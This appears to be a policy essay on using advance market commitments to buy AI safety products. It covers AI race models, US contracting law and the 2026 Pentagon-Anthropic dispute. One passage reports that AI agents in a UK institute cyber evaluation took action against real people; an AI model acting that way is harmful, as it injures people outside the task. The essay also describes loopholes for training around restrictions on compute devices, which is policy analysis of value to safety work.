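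The government could pay at most $220 million for devices. Suppose each supplier would spend $60 million on development, has a 50 percent chance of success and can make a unit for $3,000. A lone supplier would break even at a price of $9,000 per unit. Two suppliers might have to share the order, so both would take part only if the price were at least $11,000. The higher price raises the chance of getting a device from 50 to 75 percent.

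Limiting attempts matters because bad designs can pass by luck. A design with a 10 percent chance of passing on each attempt has a 27 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 65 percent chance in ten.

The contract needs a reserve tester because testing can stop unexpectedly. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most activity only around the start of October. If both laboratories have to stop, the contract should extend its deadlines by the length of the stoppage, so that a supplier doesn't lose its payment because of a delay it didn't cause.

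The draft has no co-payment, because private data centres have little reason to buy a device that restricts what they can do. The government therefore has to rely on the tests, unless it makes the agencies that install the devices pay a small share.

Even this specification has a loophole. Developers improve many models by letting them attempt tasks and learn from the results, and much of the computing in that process goes into running the model, which the device allows. A developer could do that part in a converted data centre and the rest elsewhere, so the sponsor would have to decide before signing whether this counts as training.

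### When the standard goes out of date

Suppose the device limits how much data servers can exchange, because training a large model across many servers usually takes much more communication than running it. At signing, the limit is one-eighth of what a large training run needs. If better methods halve that need every year, then after three years the limit will no longer prevent training. A supplier could then pass the original test in 2030, and the government would owe up to $220 million for devices that no longer prevented large training runs.

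The contract could let the government update the standard, but that would bring back hold-up. By 2030 the supplier would already have spent $60 million on development, so it would gain from any price above the $3,000 manufacturing cost. The government could threaten to fail the device under a new standard unless the supplier accepted $7,000 per device. A sole supplier that agreed would earn $80 million after manufacturing costs instead of $160 million. With a 0.5 chance of success, its expected earnings would be $40 million, less than the $60 million investment. A supplier that foresaw this would not start development, even without a rival.

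The government could instead reserve the right to cancel in return for compensation. To protect a sole supplier fully, it would have to pay the $160 million the supplier would have earned, so cancelling would save only the $60 million cost of making the devices. A smaller payment would save more but discourage suppliers from taking part.

Publishing a schedule of rising standards at the start would avoid the threat as long as progress was predictable. To handle surprises, an independent committee could add new training methods and attacks to the test without changing the price, and the government could pay for the redesign. The supplier would still bear the risk that no redesign could pass. A two-year commitment would leave less time for surprises, but CNAS estimates that the security work could take up to four years, which suggests that some capable suppliers could not finish in time.

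## Whether guaranteed demand would speed up the AI race

A developer could deliver the safety property a government ordered and still leave the world less safe, if the contract helped it build more capable models sooner. The developer might spend its profit on faster capability research, or the safety work might make its models more useful. New companies might also join the race because they expect to be paid.

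### Profit that a developer can spend on anything

Only the part of a payment above the developer's costs is available for other work. In the earlier example, a promise of $650 million let the developer break even on average. If the government promises $750 million, the developer expects a surplus of $50 million. Anthropic's sales bring in that much in under seven hours. The project also occupies staff and computers, so it might even slow capability research a little.

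The spare money matters more if the developer is short of cash, or if a government buys billions of dollars of AI services without conditions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can do more safety work.

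When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, extra resources raise the risk, and firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Whether today's roughly five frontier developers exceed the critical level presumably depends on how dangerous AGI would be, which is disputed.

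### When cheaper computing lowers safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, gave the safety tax a place in a mathematical model. Two developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a fixed prize, but a disaster cancels the prize and costs both developers. Two equations describe what the computing buys:

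performance = B × Xₚ^β

safety odds = A × Xₛ^α ÷ performance^θ

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing. A and B are constants. Safety odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. θ is the safety tax, and the higher it is, the harder it is to keep a more capable system safe.

If a subsidy lets both developers double their computing for each purpose, their safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). The table sets α and β at 0.5 and treats the two developers' risks as independent.

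| | Each developer's safety odds | Chance that one developer avoids disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 9 to 1 | 90 percent | 81 percent |
| After it, with θ = 0.5 | 10.7 to 1 | 91 percent | 84 percent |
| After it, with θ = 1 | 9 to 1 | 90 percent | 81 percent |
| After it, with θ = 2 | 6.4 to 1 | 86 percent | 75 percent |

With a safety tax of 2, a developer that doubles its computing for performance has to quadruple its computing for safety to keep the same odds. In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their computing between the two. Jensen and colleagues tested many combinations of values by computer and found the same turning point. Cheaper computing lowers safety whenever the safety tax, θ, is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

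Existing evidence doesn't settle which case applies to AI. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several studies in which safety training made models worse at other tasks, and says the known remedies leave a slight loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal loss from adding synthetic data to a model's original training. These studies measure how much a method reduces a given model's performance, whereas θ describes how much harder safety becomes as models improve.

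In the model, subsidising only the more cautious developer doesn't reliably reduce the risk of disaster. A very large subsidy to any one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy may prompt the rival to cut its safety spending to keep up.

The result also depends on why one developer is more cautious than the other. If it expects a disaster to be worse, subsidising its rival is often better, because the rival then feels less pressure to cut corners and the cautious developer gives up little safety in response. If it thinks safety is harder to achieve, subsidising the cautious developer helps when the two disagree strongly and only the winner can cause a disaster.

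These subsidies have no conditions, while an AMC pays only for a stated result. Jensen and colleagues suggested studying contracts that offer cheaper computing in return for a promised level of safety, similar to the conditional computing reserve described earlier. But an AMC can become an ordinary capability subsidy if its test mostly measures capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found, across dozens of models, that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability and training compute. A developer could collect a payment based on such a benchmark by training a bigger model. To prevent this, the sponsor could estimate before signing how much the score rises with model size alone, and pay only for improvement beyond that.

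### Is speed itself dangerous?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful about rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their model, two teams race for a large prize and choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money, and a team that skips them moves faster, for example at 1.5 times the speed. If a careless team wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

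With that speed advantage, skipping precautions is better for the teams as a whole when the chance of disaster is below 33 percent. Above 78 percent, teams learn to be careful without help. Between those levels, they would all do better with precautions, but careless teams keep winning and others copy them.

Han and colleagues then let one safe team speed up another, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, but helping slows the helper. Suppose giving help slows a team by 1.5 units and receiving it adds 3 units of speed. Two safe teams that help each other move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, faster than a careless team at 1.5. Teams that give help now tend to displace careless ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 2.5/(3 × 1.5), or 44 percent, instead of 78 percent without help, so development becomes both safer and faster.

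Teams that take precautions but help no one do even better, so helpers remain rare. Slowing down careless teams usually worked at least as well as rewards, but it could discourage risks that were low and worth taking. Han and colleagues therefore thought rewards were the safer choice when nobody yet knows the level of risk. They did not model a government that pays the reward itself.

Their optimism assumes that a team taking precautions faces no risk of disaster however fast it moves, and that a careless team's disaster does not directly harm anyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and that a catastrophe destroys every developer's future earnings.

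Gan's model has three developers, and each chooses how much of its computing to spend on capability research. Safety gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan sets the main case so that racing developers spend half their computing on research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all kept to the research limit that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. Gan took the 75 percent from an illustrative scenario rather than estimating it from data, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size.

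If a government's money made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old pace of research. But developers respond to the lower danger by using 61 percent of their computing for research instead of 50, so the risk falls only to 66 percent and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. For larger improvements in safety research, the loss is up to a third. The purchase is still worthwhile on these numbers. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between countries, allows for a worse result, in which users of a safer technology take so many extra risks that the benefit disappears or the overall risk rises.

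Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a more encouraging result in a model of two firms, where danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. When safety research advances faster, firms have more reason to stay within the safe limit, because they can keep improving their products without risk. Yet racing can continue even when safety research advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI. Making it less dangerous to exceed the limit favours racing. A government might therefore prefer to fund research that raises the safe limit, and be warier of safeguards that mainly soften the consequences of exceeding it.

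### Who gets paid, and for what

How a commitment divides its money also affects the incentive to race. In Gan's main case, the prize for leading makes up half of the total value at stake. If it made up only a quarter, developers would use 8 percent of their computing for capability research instead of 50 percent, and the risk would fall to 49 percent. If it made up three-quarters, they would use as much as the model allows, and the risk would rise to 81 percent.

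A payment to whoever first reaches some capability adds to the prize for leading, while an equal payment to every developer that meets a safety standard makes leading slightly less important. Neither would matter much at the scale of past AMCs. Suppose three developers are each worth $500 billion regardless of who leads, and leading is worth another $1.5 trillion. The prize for leading is then 50 percent of the $3 trillion total. Paying $1 billion to the leader would raise that share to 50.02 percent, while paying $1 billion to each developer would lower it to 49.95 percent. A capability contract could have a larger effect if companies expected bigger government orders to follow, as investors in American contractors seem to.

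New entrants are a more serious concern. In Gan's model, two developers each use 11 percent of their computing for capability research and face a 53 percent risk. With four developers, the share rises to its limit of 95 percent and the risk rises to 81 percent. Each company in a larger field has more rivals to beat, and Gan assumes that it also takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. Under a different assumption about that danger, companies sometimes slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

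Late entrants also start behind, and in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, so one company's carelessness could spread to others.

| | Payment to a frontier developer | Payment to an outside supplier |
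|---|---|---|
| For a capability | Adds to the reward for leading, often for work the developer would do anyway | Could fund another frontier developer, unless the supplier builds on existing models |
| For a safety property | Leaves little spare money if the price is close to cost, though the developer may respond by moving faster | Adds no company to the race, though developers that install the product may still move faster |

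Paying outside suppliers for safety products therefore seems least likely to speed up the race. Limiting research prizes to people outside frontier companies, as Delaney suggested, would have the same advantage.

### The case for going faster

Some people want particular kinds of AI sooner. IFP recommends that the US government accelerate defensive uses of AI and set up a consortium with industry to build and deploy verification technology. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that AI could become a strong tool for cyberdefence but that funders neglect it. It estimates that for every $400 spent each year advancing AI capabilities, philanthropists give about $1 to safety and security research, and almost none of that reaches cybersecurity. If attackers already have capable models, delaying defensive AI leaves hospitals and utilities exposed.

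National advantage is another reason. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race" and sought to remove barriers to innovation. A supporter of that goal could argue that a secure lead gives a country room to be careful. Jensen and colleagues' results partly support this. In their model, halving the price that the more productive developer pays for computing widens its lead, so it is under less pressure to cut corners. This makes a disaster less likely when the safety tax is fairly high, but when the tax is very high, no subsidy is safer. Halving Anthropic's computing bill would also cost more each quarter than the whole pneumococcal fund.

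In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest with China isn't really a race and isn't worth running. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of other leading American AI companies soon backed the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support tools that would make a slowdown possible.

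A commitment to buy defensive tools is easier to reconcile with a slower race than one meant to secure a national advantage. A government can pay for products that use existing models to find and fix software flaws, without rewarding anyone for training a more powerful model. Some of those products would also help attackers, so the contract might have to restrict who could use them.

### Conditions that limit the side effects

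A government could try to pay only the extra cost of the safety property, which would leave the developer nothing to spend on racing. But a developer with nothing to gain has little reason to take part. In the earlier example of better activity records, a promise of $40 million exactly covered the costs of a developer with a 0.8 chance of qualifying. A developer that privately put its chance at 0.7 would need about $47 million, so it would refuse the offer. If the government offered $50 million instead, the developer with the 0.8 chance would have an expected surplus of only $8 million, so paying slightly too much is probably better than paying too little. Requiring the developer to spend the surplus on safety would achieve little, because the developer could cut safety work it had planned to fund itself.

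The contract could instead require the developer to share the result with rivals. This would spread the protection and stop the winner from gaining a lead. In the $650 million example, other customers supplied $150 million. If sharing cut that to $50 million, the government would have to promise $750 million. Teams competing for a single payment also have reason to hide useful partial results, so Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for teams that publish what they find. Developers would have to share some security measures only with vetted companies, since publishing them could help thieves.

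Sharing capability research could do much more to slow the race. In Gan's model, if all developers publish every capability finding immediately, nobody can get ahead, so they slow to the pace of the common limit. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. A leading developer would also have to give up its lead, and no plausible AMC could compensate it for that. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a narrower exchange, in which a leader shares other discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology.

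A third remedy is to make payment depend on how the whole company behaves. For example, a developer might have to pass an outside audit, devote a minimum share of its computing to safety, or limit its capability research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, though it says those rules alone probably cannot fully address the risks. Requiring a minimum share of computing for safety may also achieve less than hoped. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) found that extra computing for safety helps relatively little if much safety progress happens without it, while slower capability research gives that progress more time.

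A limit on capability research addresses the race most directly, but it works poorly if only one company accepts it. In Gan's model, if one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common limit, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

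Company-wide conditions also discourage participation the most. If a condition cost Anthropic even 1 percent of its sales, the loss would be many times the $40 million promised for better records. The companies most willing to sign would be those that already met the condition, so the government would pay for little change.

One way to attract more companies is for the commitment to take effect only when enough of them have signed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a similar arrangement between two teams. A safety pledge took effect only if both agreed, and only teams that broke a pledge were punished. Under conditions where careless teams would otherwise win, this produced more safe development than punishment alone, and it still left teams free to take risks where the danger was low. With five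 frontier developers, any one could block an agreement that required all of them to sign, but an agreement that required only four would leave the fifth free to race.

Developers would also have to trust that the others were complying. Fudenberg and Koh found that the longer firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, the harder it is to sustain a slower pace, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. To enforce a limit on research, a government would therefore need to inspect developers' unreleased models, and some companies would refuse the payment rather than allow that.

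## What US government contracts with AI companies show about steering and trust

The fifth premise of the argument for steering developers is that they will believe a government's promise to pay. The United States is the most important place to test this, because most frontier developers are American and already sell to its government. Federal budget rules make long-term promises hard to keep, and a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gave other suppliers a reason to review their own contracts.

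### Why a federal promise is hard to make binding

The Antideficiency Act generally bars federal officials from committing money that Congress has not yet appropriated, meaning set aside by law for an agency to spend. If a president promised in 2026 to buy $1 billion of secure AI devices in 2031, the promise would not be binding unless Congress had already provided the money. Congress usually provides money for one year at a time, or for a few years when an agency is buying equipment. Less often, it leaves money available until the agency spends it.

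Agencies can sign multi-year contracts, generally for up to five years. But Congress may fund only the first year, and if it doesn't fund a later one, the agency cancels the rest and pays the supplier a cancellation charge, which the contract caps. Many long contracts avoid this problem by giving the agency options to buy more, which it doesn't have to use. The draft specification for a secure inference device gave suppliers until the end of 2032 to deliver, so an ordinary five-year contract signed in 2026 would expire before that deadline.

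The government can also end almost any contract when it no longer wants the product, a right known as termination for convenience. It pays for the work done so far, plus a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit the supplier expected from the rest. Suppose a company spends $60 million developing the inference device and then wins an order for 20,000 units at $11,000 each. Each unit costs $3,000 to make. If the government ends the contract after 2,000 units, the company has earned only $16 million above its manufacturing costs. It will probably lose the other $44 million, because it did the development before it had a contract.

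Suppliers have some protection in court. In the 1980s, federal regulators agreed to favourable accounting rules for savings banks that took over failing rivals, and Congress then abolished those rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court decided that the government owed the banks damages. But termination for convenience is a right under the contract, not a breach, so a supplier normally gets no damages unless it can prove bad faith, which is difficult.

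Congress could remove most of these obstacles for an AMC by providing the full sum at the start, keeping it available until the offer expired, and setting a large fee for early termination. It would then have to resist taking the money back. That risk is especially high for an open offer, because Congress can easily withdraw money that is not yet committed under a signed contract.

### A ten-year public fund and a private one that collapsed

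Congress has come close to such a promise once. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government wanted vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but these products had almost no private customers. In 2003 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years, and in 2004 it passed the Project BioShield Act, which governed how health officials could spend the money. They could sign contracts for products that might still be eight years from approval, without asking for new money every year.

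The reserve fund dealt with the problem of yearly budgets but left suppliers with other risks. In 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, almost all of it on delivery. After VaxGen had accepted the contract, regulators set out what data they would need before allowing emergency use of the vaccine. The company also had trouble keeping the vaccine stable. It missed a deadline to start a trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month, Congress changed the law so that suppliers could receive up to half of a contract's value for reaching milestones before delivery.

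BioShield bought anthrax antitoxins and a smallpox drug, among other products. But Congress moved more than $2 billion of the fund to other uses, mainly research, and returned to funding purchases year by year when the ten years ended in 2013. The government chose each supplier, so the purchases were made through advance purchase agreements, not an AMC. The history suggests that Congress can make a ten-year promise if it cares enough about the product, but that a company would be unwise to count on all of the money.

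Private sponsors don't depend on Congress, but they can go bankrupt. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for essays that changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the deadline for entries. The fund's staff resigned, and nobody was left to pay people who had already done the work. The fund had not locked the prize money in an account outside FTX's control. The World Bank's role in the pneumococcal programme had given vaccine makers that protection. The charity Open Philanthropy ran a similar essay contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes.

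### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most revealing recent case concerned an ordinary contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance and offered a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

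Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave its commercial customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the military used the model.

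In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar language for every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI would make possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

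Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon worried that a supplier that can decide which lawful operations to support might withdraw its product during one. Thayer (2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may turn down the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military use of a system that a mission depends on.

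Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree within three days. That label is meant for suppliers that could expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

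Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military. By early March, Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

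Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with the president's ban and the order to contractors. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them and had not let it respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

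On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The two courts applied different laws, but they also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives.

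On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

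### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, examined the terms OpenAI had made public in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She found that the company had accepted "any lawful use" and tied the sensitive cases to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. Under OpenAI's terms, the government is the first to decide what those laws and policies allow.

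Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI's products. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman pointed out that "intentionally" might still allow surveillance that is a by-product of another task. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

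OpenAI kept one form of control that Anthropic lacked. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company can monitor them and block some uses, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. Tillipman thought this might be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can stop a forbidden use as it happens. It may conflict with the rest of the contract, since nobody has said whose decision prevails if OpenAI's software blocks a lawful use. Hegseth's January memo told officials to prefer models without such constraints. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

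### A standard clause for the rest of government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, tried to add similar terms to civilian contracts. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have let the government use any AI system it bought "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies, but it did not require suppliers to retrain their models. It also banned foreign AI and required suppliers to follow "unbiased AI principles" from a 2025 presidential order against "woke AI".

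Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a softer version on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government's right to use a model now covered only the purposes set out in each contract. Suppliers did not have to hand over trade secrets or the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections.

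GSA issued the final wording at the end of September. The table compares some terms in the three versions. The final terms come from Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which purchases it covers | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data | Language models the government itself is buying |
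| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", with diversity programmes named as a dogma | The same principles without that example | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| When the government can suspend a model | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing a model | Reasonable costs, with no limit | Limited, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the fault | At most 25 percent of the order |

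The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets agencies use it before GSA formally changes its regulations. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that GSA planned to include the clause in its main government-wide contracts in November.

In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI, which she considered unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also preferred the shorter version but thought an official could still use the accuracy requirement to put political pressure on a supplier. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase nobody has defined.

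One of the final terms does address safety, by requiring a supplier to tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails. The clause gives agencies a warning, but it doesn't prevent the supplier from making the change or reward it for making a model safer.

### When voluntary testing becomes a condition of sale

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their capabilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but technology leaders objected and a planned signing ceremony did not take place. The signed order expressly rules out using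 the scheme as authority for a compulsory licence.

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) argues that the government can make the tests compulsory for its suppliers without a licensing scheme. Congress could pass a law requiring agencies to buy only from developers that take part, or the White House could do the same through purchasing rules. The Energy Department has already done something similar with the unbiased AI principles, by making compliance a condition of payment and extending the requirement to subcontractors at every level.

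An agency could also act without a new rule by giving extra credit to bidders whose models have gone through the tests. Suppose two companies bid for a contract and score 85 and 82 points out of 100. If testing is worth five points and only the second company has done it, the second company wins by 87 to 85. The first company will probably volunteer for the tests next time. Once every serious bidder takes part, the agency loses little by excluding those that don't.

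Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services. It began as White House guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling these services to the government, and later became law. Requirements like these can affect companies that never sign a federal contract, because a contractor that builds its product on another company's model needs that company's cooperation to comply.

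She wrote in June, before the government's August deadline for designing the tests, so her argument is a forecast. The developers' response fits it so far. OpenAI promised early access within days of the signing, and Anthropic praised the order. They may have wanted to prevent a stricter law, but Anthropic's recent dispute with the Pentagon may also have influenced them.

Early testing could make frontier AI safer, and the government would get it without paying a separate reward. But the current scheme would be a poor basis for an AMC, because a company can't design a product to meet a classified standard, and the order gives developers no right to see their results or challenge a decision.

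### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the broader pattern "regulation by contract". Rules about surveillance and autonomous weapons now come partly from private agreements between the government and individual suppliers, rather than from laws that apply to everyone. These agreements bind only the parties that signed them. The public usually can't read them, and the parties can change them whenever they both agree, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within a few days.

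Enforcement is also weak when the buyer is the government. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the contract normally has to keep working and ask for money later, which doesn't stop the disputed use. The Pentagon's deals with AI companies may give suppliers even less protection. Anthropic's was an "other transaction", an agreement outside the usual purchasing rules in which the parties have only the remedies they negotiated. A supplier could try to withdraw its product, but Tillipman cites a report that the administration was prepared to use its powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

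Purchasing conditions have advantages, some of which Tillipman herself describes. They can take effect much sooner than a law and change products used well beyond government. When Congress required agencies to buy technology that disabled people could use, many suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to sell a separate government version. Other large customers then began asking for the same evidence of accessibility. A purchasing rule on protection against model theft could spread to banks and hospitals in the same way.

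Congress approved the accessibility rules and suppliers could read them, but neither is true of the Pentagon's AI agreements. Tillipman proposes a similar system for frontier models, in which the Commerce Department's testing centre would publish the standard, accredited outside laboratories would do much of the testing, and the NSA would supply only the secret details about threats. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, but officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing them.

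Supporters of the Pentagon could reply that the alternative in Anthropic's case was a private company's usage policy, not a public law, and that voters had no say in that policy either. This is a fair objection to letting suppliers decide how the military may fight. It also strengthens the case for Congress to settle the question, because neither Anthropic's policy nor Hegseth's memo went through a public process.

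### Did buying power change what developers did?

The Pentagon changed Anthropic's conduct mostly before it made any threats. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations, but it kept the last two despite the ultimatum and the ban. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" language, although nobody outside the company knows whether it would have insisted on stricter terms with a less demanding customer. In both cases, the Pentagon pressed the developer to set fewer limits.

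Whether that makes AI less safe depends partly on who should set the limits. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations the military carries out. But Anthropic also objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, because it had tested Claude and did not trust it with the task. Suppliers are likely to report fewer such doubts if the buyer penalises them for it.

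The contract's value contributed little to the Pentagon's influence. Its $200 million ceiling was about a day of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. The bans put far more revenue at risk because they also covered Anthropic's sales to defence contractors, and the company says its March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. An AMC carries no comparable threat, since a developer that ignores one only forgoes the reward. The Pentagon's influence over its suppliers is therefore weak evidence that a promise to buy would have the same effect.

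Other groups also influenced the terms. OpenAI tightened its agreement after protests from employees and customers, and suppliers persuaded GSA to drop its broadest demands before most agencies had used the clause. A government that wants extra safety features may therefore have to bargain for them, even with companies that value its business.

None of these cases involved a government offering to pay more for a safer system. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, GSA wanted control over its data and politically neutral answers, and the testing order relied on developers volunteering. These cases show that the US government can influence AI companies, but not what would happen if it guaranteed to buy systems that met a safety requirement.

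### Would a developer invest on the strength of such a promise?

The Pentagon had never offered an advance market commitment, so it did not break one. The table compares its agreement with Anthropic to the kind of commitment the 2005 vaccine working group proposed.

| | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement | An AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be paid | Anthropic | Any supplier that qualifies |
| What the buyer owes | Up to $200 million, with no promise to spend it | A guaranteed price for qualifying sales, until the fund runs out |
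| What the supplier must provide | AI services, on terms the Pentagon later wanted to change | A product that meets a standard written in advance |
| Who settles doubts about whether it qualifies | The buyer, at first | An independent committee |

The dispute still matters for an AMC because the same government would have to keep its promise to buy. Anthropic had spent 18 months getting its security clearance and had adapted its products for the military before the Pentagon demanded new terms. The demand resembles hold-up, though it failed because Anthropic had plenty of other customers.

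The more a developer doubts that the government will pay, the larger the promise it needs. In the earlier example, a developer with a 0.5 chance of success needed a promise of $650 million. If it thinks the government is only 80 percent likely to pay after a success, it needs about $813 million, because 80 percent of that is roughly $650 million. If it thinks payment is only 50 percent likely, it needs $1.3 billion.

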